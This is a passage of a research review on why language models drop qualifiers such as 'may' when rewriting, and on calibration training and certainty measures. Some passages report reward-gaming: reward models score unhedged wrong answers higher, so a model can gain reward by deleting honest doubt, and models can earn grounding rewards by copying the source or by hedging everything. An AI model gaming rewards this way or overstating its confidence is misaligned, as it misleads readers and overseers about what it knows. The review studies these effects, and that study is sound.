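Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, repeated the test with controlled answers and five reward models. One was the model that Zhou and colleagues had used, and another led a public leaderboard. The team took right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some. If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, $U$ the hedge and $r$ the reward, a sensible ranking is

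$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without a hedge, although a warning should make a wrong answer less harmful and so raise its score. Hedging the right answer also reduced how often it outscored a wrong one, by 22.6% on average. A language model trained on such rewards can earn a higher reward by deleting "I'm not entirely sure", regardless of its confidence.

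Much of this bias turned out to be simple enough to remove without retraining. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal states for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each new internal state $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

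Afterwards, the reward models still scored direct answers above hedged ones where they could identify the right answer, but scored hedged answers higher where they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

A similar correction for the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high" worked less consistently. For one reward model, it roughly doubled the correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and correctness, from 0.18 to 0.39. For the top model on the leaderboard, the full correction lowered this correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and a half-strength version left it unchanged. The correction evidently removed some useful information about confidence.

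Some developers use language models as judges instead of trained reward models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most such judges marked down answers that expressed confidence or doubt, especially doubt, though the effect was smaller in larger models. It warns that these judges may not rate such answers as humans would. If so, a developer who replaces human raters with a model could introduce a bias against hedges that the human raters didn't have.

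These tests all concern doubts a model expresses about its own answer. A "may" copied from a paper is different, because a reward model given the paper could recognize that the word belongs there. Fein and colleagues also didn't train a language model on the biased rewards, so their results don't show how much of the bias it would learn.

### Confidence before and after training

Preference training might change a model's wording without changing how sure it is. The evidence suggests that the later stages of training as a whole (post-training) change both. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and to their post-trained versions. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts:

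| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Errors among confident answers, base | Errors among confident answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. This is partly because post-trained models answer confidently far more often, whether right or wrong. The share of confident answers that were wrong still rose by a factor of about 3 to 10, which is a serious loss of reliability.

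They attribute the "vast majority" of the increase to changes in the models' weights rather than to the chat format around each question, but their own comparison doesn't support this. When they removed the chat format from three post-trained models, 51% of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B. The format presumably has this effect only because post-training taught the models to respond to it, so training is still a likely cause. But the confidence seems to depend partly on the chat format.

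About two-thirds of the confident errors also stayed the same when the researchers asked again ten times, so a test of faithful uncertainty would not penalize a model for stating them without hedging.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found the same loss of calibration after post-training, and others in which reward models favored high confidence regardless of correctness. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested whether 11 frontier models would abstain when told the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, a penalty of 25 makes answering worthwhile only above 96% confidence (25/26). The models hardly ever abstained at any penalty. The paper attributes this to post-training, but tests of finished models can't show which training stage was responsible.

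### Four explanations for lost qualifiers

None of this shows why a model turns "may reduce" into "reduces" when it rewrites a text. There are at least four explanations, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence from rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of genre: news stories and summaries in the training data contain fewer qualifiers | A base model already drops them, especially in a journalistic style | Models changed certainty more in news versions than in paraphrases |
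| Compression: qualifiers take up space | Losses grow as the limit on length gets tighter | Shorter versions sounded more certain, but so did many of equal length |
| Preference training: raters and reward models favor unhedged text | Losses jump when preference training begins | No comparison of stages yet |
| Prior belief: a model strengthens what it already accepts | Losses are rarer for findings the model doubts | No meaningful relationship in the one direct test |

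Prior belief seems the weakest explanation for qualifications lost in rewriting, but it matters when a model learns a claim. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave a false claim before training predicted fairly well whether the model would absorb it ($r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests). So a model may more readily learn "The drug may reduce pain" as fact if the claim already seemed likely, yet treat likely and unlikely findings alike when it summarizes them.

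The other three possible causes are hard to separate because one can work through another. Fine-tuning on sample answers is a form of imitation, so a loss at that stage could come from answers that lacked hedges. Preference training can also encourage compression. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalized long answers, probably because their developers had overcorrected an earlier bias toward length. A model trained with such a reward model could drop a qualification like "in a small trial of adults" even if nobody had rated answers for caution.

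### The same test at every checkpoint

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same rewriting test to one model at each stage of its training. Some open models already have saved versions, called checkpoints, that would allow this. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 saved after each of four stages: pretraining, fine-tuning on sample answers, preference training, and training with rewards for checkable answers. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used dozens more from OLMo 3's pretraining.

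*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared models across training stages to study a related question, whether a model agrees with an opinion in the user's prompt. Post-training increased agreement in all four open model families tested. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect rose from +19 to +42, most sharply at preference training, which a test of only the finished model would not have shown.

To test for lost qualifiers, researchers could give each model some texts about invented drugs, which its training data would not cover, and others about real findings that it rates as true or doubtful. The model would rewrite every text as a paraphrase, a news item and a summary, each at full length and at half length. The researchers should count changes to tense, quantifiers, hedges and attribution separately, since Llama 3.3 broadened medical claims without reliably making findings sound more certain.

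Base models are awkward to test because they often continue a question instead of answering it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* therefore began each prompt with three worked examples, in versions with and without lists and bold type. In a rewriting test, the examples would also teach the model whether to keep "may". One solution is to test every checkpoint with each of two sets of examples, one that keeps qualifiers and one that drops them. A base model may also drop a hedge simply because it is bad at the task, so a short comprehension test at each stage would help.

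If the base model already removed most of the qualifiers, especially from news items, imitation would be the best explanation. If the losses began at preference training and remained when length was fixed, the preferences would be the most likely cause. To confirm this, the researchers could train two copies of the checkpoint from just before that stage, one on the original comparisons and one on a set in which hedged answers are preferred as often as unhedged ones. Zhou and colleagues suggested something similar, swapping labels in the preference data, but warned that it could introduce new biases.

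The answer might not hold for commercial models. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that recent frontier models resisted leading questions in a way that none of the open models did at any stage. The reason may be that their developers use a training step that the open recipes lack. Some developers may also reward calibration directly. Only a company that keeps its own checkpoints could run the full test on those models.

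## Training models to use calibrated language

Training with a reward model that penalizes hedged answers can make a language model hedge less. Several teams have instead tried rewarding models for expressing confidence that matches their accuracy. To do this, they have to decide how to score confidence and what probability a word like "probably" stands for.

### The Brier score

Let $a$ be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let $q$ be the confidence that a reader takes from its wording. Calibrated wording means, as before, that a share $q$ of the claims conveyed with confidence $q$ are true. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, gives each claim a penalty:

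$$\text{penalty} = (q - a)^2$$

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time. If it writes "probably" and the reader takes that as 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 for a right answer and 0.49 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. If it writes "certainly" and the reader takes that as 1, the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or 0.30 on average. For a claim with probability $p$ of being true, the general formula is

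$$\text{expected penalty} = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The wording affects only the second term, which is smallest when $q = p$. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by sounding more or less confident than it should. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The Brier score also rewards discrimination. A second model might also be right 70% of the time, but convey 90% confidence on half of the questions and 50% on the other half, and be right at those rates. Both models are calibrated, but the second has an expected penalty of only 0.17. Many of the results below use expected calibration error instead. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. Both models would score a perfect 0 on this measure.

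### The same word for two readers

A different reader might take "probably" as 0.5 and discount "certainly" to 0.85. For the model that is right 70% of the time, this reverses the ranking of the two words:

| Wording | First reader's confidence | Penalty | Second reader's confidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "Certainly" | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

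The model would learn to write "probably" if trained on the first reader's scores and "certainly" if trained on the second's. The second reader isn't unusual, since people in Budescu's experiments also interpreted the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. But a model trained on the second reader's scores would make the first reader overconfident.

Disagreement between readers about what a word means increases their expected penalty, even when their average interpretation is right. If half of them take "probably" as 0.5 and half as 0.9, the average is 0.7, but every reader has an expected penalty of 0.25. Writing "70%" avoids the increase.

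### Training with a simulated reader

In 2024, two teams added a simulated reader to training. Their models are long out of date, but the designs are still useful.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and Claude 2 merged them into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. The team then fine-tuned the model on the merged paragraphs. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards:

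1. The model writes a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question.
2. A simulated reader sees the question and the paragraph, lists the possible answers it finds there, and gives each a probability.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

A paragraph that leads the reader to put 60% on the right answer earns −0.5, and one that leads the reader to put 5% on it earns −3.0. These are the calibration errors of readers' forecasts, with a comparison model that the team had trained only to get facts right:

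| Questions and readers | Trained for facts only | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated readers | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Science exams, simulated readers | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Biomedicine, simulated readers | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |

The first column is easy to beat. Its figures equal the share of wrong answers because the comparison model didn't express doubt and readers apparently took every answer as certain. The team had told them to ignore their own knowledge. The improvement from stage 1 to stage 2 is better evidence that the reader-based reward works. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. In biomedicine, however, readers' confidence was still off by 34 percentage points on average.

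Band and colleagues point out that many of the model's confidence statements are percentages, which leave readers little to interpret. The experiment therefore shows less about words such as "probably". Confidence statements also can't supply an answer the model lacks. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, who was born in South Africa, the trained model wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland".

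Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, replaced the forecast with a decision to accept or reject an answer. Mistral-7B answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A second copy of the model acted as the listener and judged whether to accept each response, with the answer itself blanked out so that only the wording could persuade it. The team then ranked the outcomes:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
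2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

They used about 14,000 pairs of responses, ranked this way, for preference training. Five people then judged answers from before and after training, leaving out questions whose answers they knew:

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
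| After training | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers from the trained model and almost as many right ones. Some of this improvement probably came from the model declining to answer rather than from better hedging. In a separate automatic test, it gave no answer to 25% of questions, up from under 1% before training.

The model also learned to express confidence through its tone. When asked the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered "December", stated 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Before training, it had supported the same answer by claiming to remember reading about the attack in school. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues admit that people may find the new tone annoying.

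### Adding confidence to a reward for right answers

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers often train them with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a numerical confidence $q$ as well, and subtracted the Brier penalty:

$$\text{reward} = a - (q-a)^2$$

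Without the first term, a model could avoid the Brier penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an honest answer with 70% confidence would have an expected penalty of 0.21. With the first term included, the honest answer has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is 0.49 for $p = 0.7$. The deliberately wrong answer has a reward of 0, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer.

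Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would remove this guarantee. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher. Band and colleagues could use a logarithm because they scored the probability that the reader gave to the *right* answer, which a deliberately wrong paragraph would lower.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some paragraphs so that the model sometimes lacked the evidence. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained only for correctness, and its accuracy was about one percentage point lower. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for correctness training and 0.40 for the model before either kind of training. Asking the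 correctness-trained model to analyze its own uncertainty reduced its error on the original questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On unfamiliar questions, the trained model could still give high confidence to answers that contradict each other. The method also expresses confidence as numbers, so someone still has to choose the words to convey it in ordinary prose.

### Matching hedges to the model's own answers

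The methods so far need right answers to train on. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, need only the questions, because they train for faithful uncertainty instead of calibration. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), has five steps:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. Its confidence in an answer is the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
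3. A table based on studies of human readers converts that share to a hedge, such as "likely" for 55–70% and "very likely" for 80–90%.
4. A second model works the hedge into the answer.
5. The team fine-tunes the original model on the hedged answers.

The table's range for "likely" overlaps the IPCC's range of 66–100% by only four percentage points. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that confident errors still go unmarked.

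FUT raised OLMo2 13B's banded score for faithful uncertainty from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated. Asking the model to hedge raised it to only 0.58. FUT lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions. A different list of hedges scored 0.80, so the gains didn't depend on the exact choice of hedges.

Some of the resulting sentences are odd. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." On the main test set, more than half of its answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". The questions were hard and its answers were usually uncertain, so low confidence was appropriate. But "It is impossible that Elsley directed it" is a firm claim that he didn't, when the answer was only a guess that he did. A person would say "I don't know" or "Elsley, at a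 guess". The score rewards a match between two numbers and doesn't measure what the sentence would tell someone who wanted an answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to teach a model to give each sentence a confidence score that matches the consistency of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then rewrites the text, turning the scores into hedges that suit the audience. A developer could therefore change the wording for different readers without retraining the model.

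Their training method, RLMF, also has the model predict what share of its confidence scores are faithful. If $F$ is the true share and $\hat F$ the prediction, responses with above-average faithfulness get their faithfulness advantage multiplied by

$$1 + Z, \qquad Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

These are the average scores on ten sets of questions. They use a revised version of the banded score, so they aren't directly comparable with the FUT results above.

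| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Special prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Even with the special prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, so small models can do better than much larger ones at this task. RLMF also preserved or improved accuracy, whereas FUT lowered Qwen's accuracy from 55% to 38% in this comparison.

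Liu and colleagues emphasize that RLMF improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%, but that was for Qwen, and the gain for Llama was 9%. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from self-assessment. A model whose prediction is wrong by 30 percentage points still gets a multiplier of 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a multiplier of 1, so part of the gain might come from just giving good responses nearly twice the weight.

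Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to FUT's in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness. Unlike the LACIE experiment, this evaluation did not test whether the hedges helped people make better decisions.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes another rewriting method, which uses a list of hedges that gives each phrase a distribution of perceived confidence instead of a single range. The distributions could capture disagreement between readers, although they come from a group of language models, not people.

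### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

If a model consistently wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, readers could in principle learn what it meant by the word, even though people don't use it that way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, by Gabrielle Liu and Arman Cohan, tests whether models are this consistent. For each hedge, they averaged a model's confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge, with confidence again measured by the consistency of repeated answers. They did this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

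Within one set of questions, the average confidence for a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16. On other sets, the errors were 0.12 to 0.29. For several models, the same hedge went with lower confidence on sets where the model got fewer answers right. A reader who had learned what "probably" meant in a model's answers about films could therefore misread it in the model's answers about medicine.

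The hedges also differed little from one another, with a standard deviation between 8% and 29% of their average. For GPT-5 it was 16%, so if its average confidence were 0.8, a typical hedge would lie within about 0.13 of that. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across sets, but it also had one of the two smallest spreads, and hedges that all mean nearly the same thing can't shift much relative to one another.

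The order of the hedges looked more stable, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges. With it included, the rankings on different sets had a correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. For these models, a reader learns more from whether there is a hedge than from which hedge it is.

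The study used standard versions of the models, not versions trained with FUT or RLMF. Those methods tie each hedge to a fixed range of confidence, so they might make its meaning more stable. The same test could show whether they do.

### Whose confidence the words express

All of these methods match hedges to the model's confidence in its answer or to the chance that the answer is right. A faithful summary instead has to keep the source's tense, quantifiers, hedges and attribution. If a team wrote that its drug "may reduce pain in some patients", the summary keeps "may" and "some", however sure the model is that the drug works.

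Matching a model's wording to its own confidence can conflict with preserving the confidence expressed in a source. Suppose later trials have shown that the drug works, and the model says so every time it is asked. Training for faithful uncertainty would favor "The drug reduces pain", which is a good answer to "Does the drug work?" but a poor summary of the original paper. If the model doubts a finding that a paper states firmly, the same training would favor adding a "possibly" that isn't in the paper.

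Using FUT on summaries wouldn't solve this, because it measures confidence by counting contradictions. Suppose five of ten summaries contain "The drug reduces pain" and the other five "The drug may reduce pain". Neither sentence contradicts the other, so FUT would give each a confidence of 1 and hedge neither. "The drug reduced pain in 120 adults" doesn't contradict "The drug reduces pain" either, so FUT can't detect these changes, even though they make a summary unfaithful.

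The rewriting prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* reflects a similar assumption. It instructs a model to change a response's hedges but keep its meaning, because "we are only adjusting the tone". That is reasonable when the hedges express the model's own confidence, but in a report of someone else's paper, changing "suggests" to "shows" changes the report's claim.

Some answers need to express both how strongly a paper makes a claim and how well the evidence supports it, as in "The paper suggests that the drug may reduce pain, but later trials make this unlikely." "Suggests" and "may" should match the paper's wording, and "unlikely" should match the later evidence. A single confidence score for the whole sentence would mix the two.

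### A design for scope-preserving training

Nobody seems to have published a trial of training aimed specifically at preserving tense, quantifiers, hedges and attribution, although one may exist. The obvious starting point would be preference training on paired rewrites, in which a faithful version competes with versions that change one qualifier. Both kinds of error should appear:

| Qualifier | Source | Too strong or broad | Too weak or narrow |
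|---|---|---|---|
| Tense and time | The drug reduced pain throughout the trial | The drug reduces pain | The drug reduced pain at first |
| Quantifier | Most patients improved | All patients improved | A few patients improved |
| Hedge | The drug probably reduces pain | The drug reduces pain | The drug might reduce pain |
| Attribution | The authors reported that the drug reduces pain | The authors discovered that the drug reduces pain | The authors claimed that the drug reduces pain |

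The preferred version should use different words from the source where possible. Otherwise the model may learn only to copy the qualifier.

For reinforcement learning, the penalty could add up the changes in each part of a claim's scope. Let $s_k(x)$ be a score for one part of the scope of text $x$, such as the range of cases or the strength of the claim, and let $w_k$ be its weight. For a source $x$ and a rewrite $x'$,

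$$\text{penalty} = \sum_k w_k \,\left|\, s_k(x') - s_k(x) \,\right|$$

For attribution, the difference could be 0 if the rewrite credits the claim to the same source and 1 if it doesn't. Using absolute values prevents a weakened claim from canceling out a strengthened one, and prevents a hedge from offsetting a claim that is too broad.

A developer might want to penalize exaggeration more heavily than understatement, because telling a patient that an unproven drug works could do serious harm. But if the penalty is three times as large and the strength of the source's claim is unclear, a model minimizes its expected penalty by choosing wording at the 25th percentile of the plausible range. It will then understate most claims. Equal weights avoid this bias, but they also penalize a missed warning no more than an unnecessary one.

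Existing checks mostly test for exaggeration. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judging summaries. Four of its six questions about certainty test only whether the summary overstates the source. Singha Roy and colleagues' SmoothScore penalizes claims that are stronger or broader than the evidence. If either were the only reward, a model could score well by hedging everything.

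One way to guard against blanket hedging is to include plenty of firm statements in the training and test sets. If 80 of 100 sources are tentative, a model can get 80 right by adding "may" to every sentence. If only half are tentative, this method gets 50 right. Researchers should also report results separately for tentative and firm sources, since an average could hide the fact that a model makes them all sound alike.

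*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) notes that a weaker claim can correct an exaggeration, preserve a real limitation or introduce a doubt that the source never raised. In a faithful summary, an added hedge is right without further explanation only when it preserves a real limitation. If the researchers exaggerated, the summary should report their claim at full strength and attribute any correction to someone else.

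The closest published work rewards models for writing statements that their sources support. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models can earn these rewards by copying the source, and that common defenses only move the problem elsewhere. Copying would preserve every "may", but it would be useless to a patient who couldn't understand the original. Training models to preserve the scope of claims would therefore also require rewarding plain wording. It would also require checking that the model hadn't avoided penalties by leaving out difficult findings.

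Developers could also do this with a simulated reader like Band and colleagues'. The reader would see only the rewrite and forecast the answers to questions about the source, such as "Did the trial include children?" or "Did the authors present the effect as established?" A proper scoring rule would penalize a rewrite that made the reader too sure or not sure enough, including one that left out the information and forced the reader to guess. Developers would still have to choose the questions, and if none covered the trial's length, training would do little to make the model keep "for six weeks".

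## The reliability of the measures

Researchers have measured lost qualifiers in at least five ways: using lists of hedge words, running programs trained to score certainty, coding grammatical form, pairing each condition with the cue that qualifies it, and asking a language model to judge. These methods can give opposite results for the same summary.

### One summary, six verdicts

Suppose the paper on the back-pain drug ends with three sentences:

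> The drug reduced pain in 130 of 200 adults over six weeks. One patient had possible hepatitis. The trial was too small to show whether the drug is safe in older people.

A model shortens them to two:

> According to the authors, the drug reduces pain in adults. One patient may have had hepatitis.

The summary changes a count into a generic statement and the past tense into the present. It also omits the six weeks and the open question about older people, but keeps the doubt about hepatitis. The first three verdicts below follow from the instruments' rules, and the other three are predictions based on how the instruments behaved in tests.

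| Instrument | What it compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge word list | One hedge in 32 words, then one in 16 | Hedging has doubled |
| Cue-and-target annotation | "Possible" hepatitis, then "may have had" | Certainty preserved |
| Grammatical form | "Reduced", then "reduces" | Overgeneralization |
| Trained certainty scorer | Two unhedged statements about pain | Probably no change |
| Model judge of certainty | The same two statements | Hard to predict, since "reduces" may sound firmer and "according to the authors" less firm |
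| SmoothScore's judge | The claim about pain, without its attribution, and the whole source | Probably needs a caveat or a narrower scope |

Only the last of these is likely to register the missing safety question.

### Word lists and trained scorers

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, tested how much a list of hedge words misses. Raters used a six-point scale to score how certain scientific findings sounded. The number of hedges in a finding correlated with its score at 0.55, explaining about 30% of the variation. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses obvious doubt but contains no listed hedge.

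Even the 0.55 is inflated, because the researchers deliberately included many hedged sentences. They also fitted a formula that weights each hedge word and tested it on findings not used in the fitting. The correlation was −0.02, largely because few of those findings contained a hedge. A word list is good enough to show that scientists now write "may" less often, but not to judge whether a particular summary sounds too sure.

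The team then trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict the ratings. The correlation rose to 0.63, or 0.57 on randomly chosen findings. They ran the best version of this scorer on 6,586 matched pairs and found that news stories expressed less certainty than abstracts, contrary to earlier studies.

Two of their choices may have contributed to this result. They counted imprecise numbers as uncertainty, so a journalist who rounds 252 patients to "about 250" seems to express doubt. They also kept only the part of each news sentence after the reporting verb. "Scientists have discovered that the drug works" became "the drug works", while an abstract could keep its "We conclude that". A news story's score therefore couldn't rise for "discovered" or fall for "suggests".

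Belem and colleagues had models edit scientific findings to sound more or less certain, and also found that certainty scorers can miss the increases. Pei and Jurgens's scorer gave "These findings suggested the importance of liver pathogenesis in SMA" 0.997 out of 1 for the certainty of its framing, so changing "suggested" to "strongly support" could raise the score only to 0.999. A second scorer, rebuilt from Wührl and colleagues' labels, had the same weakness. On a scale from −2 to 2, its scores changed by a median of −1.03 for weakened findings and 0.04 for strengthened ones. Scorers that detect losses of certainty but miss gains will make rewriting look more cautious than it is.

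### Comparing two texts directly

A judge that sees both versions of a finding can compare them without an absolute scale. When GPT-5.4-mini compared edited findings with the originals and reasoned step by step, it identified 99 of 100 weakened versions and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. Many of the edits, such as an added "definitely", were easy to spot.

Belem and colleagues then had 129 people compare 240 real pairs, 20 per person. People agreed only weakly, with an alpha of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average person. Ignoring ties, the judge would put two items in the same order as the consensus about 74% of the time, and the average person would do so 67% of the time. The judge therefore matches the consensus better than one randomly chosen reader does,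 but that is an easy standard to meet when readers agree so little.

Pei and Jurgens's raters agreed much better, with an alpha of 0.67. But the researchers had trained them, kept only those who matched a reference set of ratings, and held several rounds of discussion. The raters also scored separate sentences that varied widely in certainty, which is easier than comparing two versions of one claim. Their agreement shows that people can learn a common standard, but 0.25 is probably closer to how ordinary readers would respond. If so, part of the disagreement arises because people understand the words differently, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did, and a better judge couldn't remove it.

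A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the judge draws the line between "no clear difference" and "slightly more certain" in the right place. The certainty distortion rate depends on that line because it counts even slight changes. In another 100 edited pairs, both versions were meant to be equally certain, but the judge consistently found a difference in 13 (nine increases and four decreases). If that error rate carries over to other texts, a model that never changed certainty would still get a distortion rate of about 13%. The rates of 38% to 64% for paraphrased scientific findings are far above this, but GPT-5.4-nano's 13% for X-ray sentences in plain language is about the same.

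The 13% figure is rough. Researchers who checked a sample of these pairs by hand agreed poorly about which were really equal (kappa 0.22), and the final version of the judge used a different prompt.

The measured rates depend heavily on the scorer. When the team rescored the news versions with the rebuilt scorer, Claude Haiku's distortion rate fell from 75% to 39% and Gemini's from 75% to 42%. All five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it, even though this scorer is bad at detecting increases. The evidence that models tend to raise certainty in news versions is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

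Single verdicts deserve less trust than either. One radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model changed this to "difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid". The judge called the new version clearly more certain, which is hard to defend. The rebuilt scorer made an equally odd mistake in another report, where "difficult to exclude" became "hard to rule out" and the scorer moved the sentence from its lowest level of certainty to its highest.

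### Checks on SmoothScore and the clinical benchmark

Two of the researchers behind SmoothScore scored 73 claims by hand. The judge, GPT-5, gave the same score as the first annotator on 56% of them and came within one point on 93%. The two annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 58% and 96%. However, of the claims that the judge scored as materially smoothed (3 or higher), the first annotator scored only 62% that high. Correcting the published shares would also require knowing how many smoothed claims the judge missed.

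Singha Roy and colleagues tried two other judges on the same claims. These are the average scores, where higher means more smoothing:

| Scored by | Luna's claims | DR Tulu's claims | Gemini Deep Research's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

Everyone ranked the systems in the same order, but the scores depend heavily on the judge. Claude gave Luna a worse average than GPT-5 gave DR Tulu. GPT-5 was also more lenient than the annotator toward Luna, another OpenAI model, and harsher toward the other two. This widened the gap between Luna and Gemini Deep Research from 0.75 to 1.33. The other two judges produced even wider gaps, of about 1.5, so favoritism is probably not the reason. The 73 claims apparently included none from the Claude agents, so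 nobody has checked those scores against a person's.

For the clinical benchmark, two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the extracted pairs and found 82% correct on average (kappa 0.61). At that rate, about 1,650 of the 9,184 pairs contain an error. Even if all of those pairs were counted as failures, a model that always kept the right level of certainty would still score about 82%. The models scored only 34% to 46%, so extraction errors alone can't explain their results.

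But the reviewers checked pairs from the source documents, not from the models' versions. Du and colleagues drew their list of cues from research on clinical uncertainty and clinical notes, whereas a good patient version avoids clinical phrasing. "Negative for pneumonia" might become "You don't have pneumonia", which is faithful but contains none of the cues their main table lists for a condition that is certainly absent. If the program misses such rewordings, it could count a plain denial as a lost cue. Plain negations make up 3,233 of the 9,184 pairs, so this could matter a lot. It is also unclear what happened to the 8% to 16% of kept conditions that fit none of the reported outcomes. Checking a few hundred of the models' sentences by hand would show how serious these problems are.

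The five levels also don't include "certainly present", so the benchmark can't record the potentially harmful mistake of turning a firm diagnosis of pneumonia into "possible pneumonia". The low rate of added doubt, about 1% to 2%, therefore doesn't show that models keep firm diagnoses firm.

### Attribution, warrant and other languages

These instruments handle attribution worse than any other part of a claim's scope. SmoothScore's extraction step removes it, as did Pei and Jurgens's method for news sentences. Belem and colleagues treat it as one more marker of certainty, so their judge may register a missing "the authors found that" as a gain in confidence without showing that someone else is now vouching for the claim.

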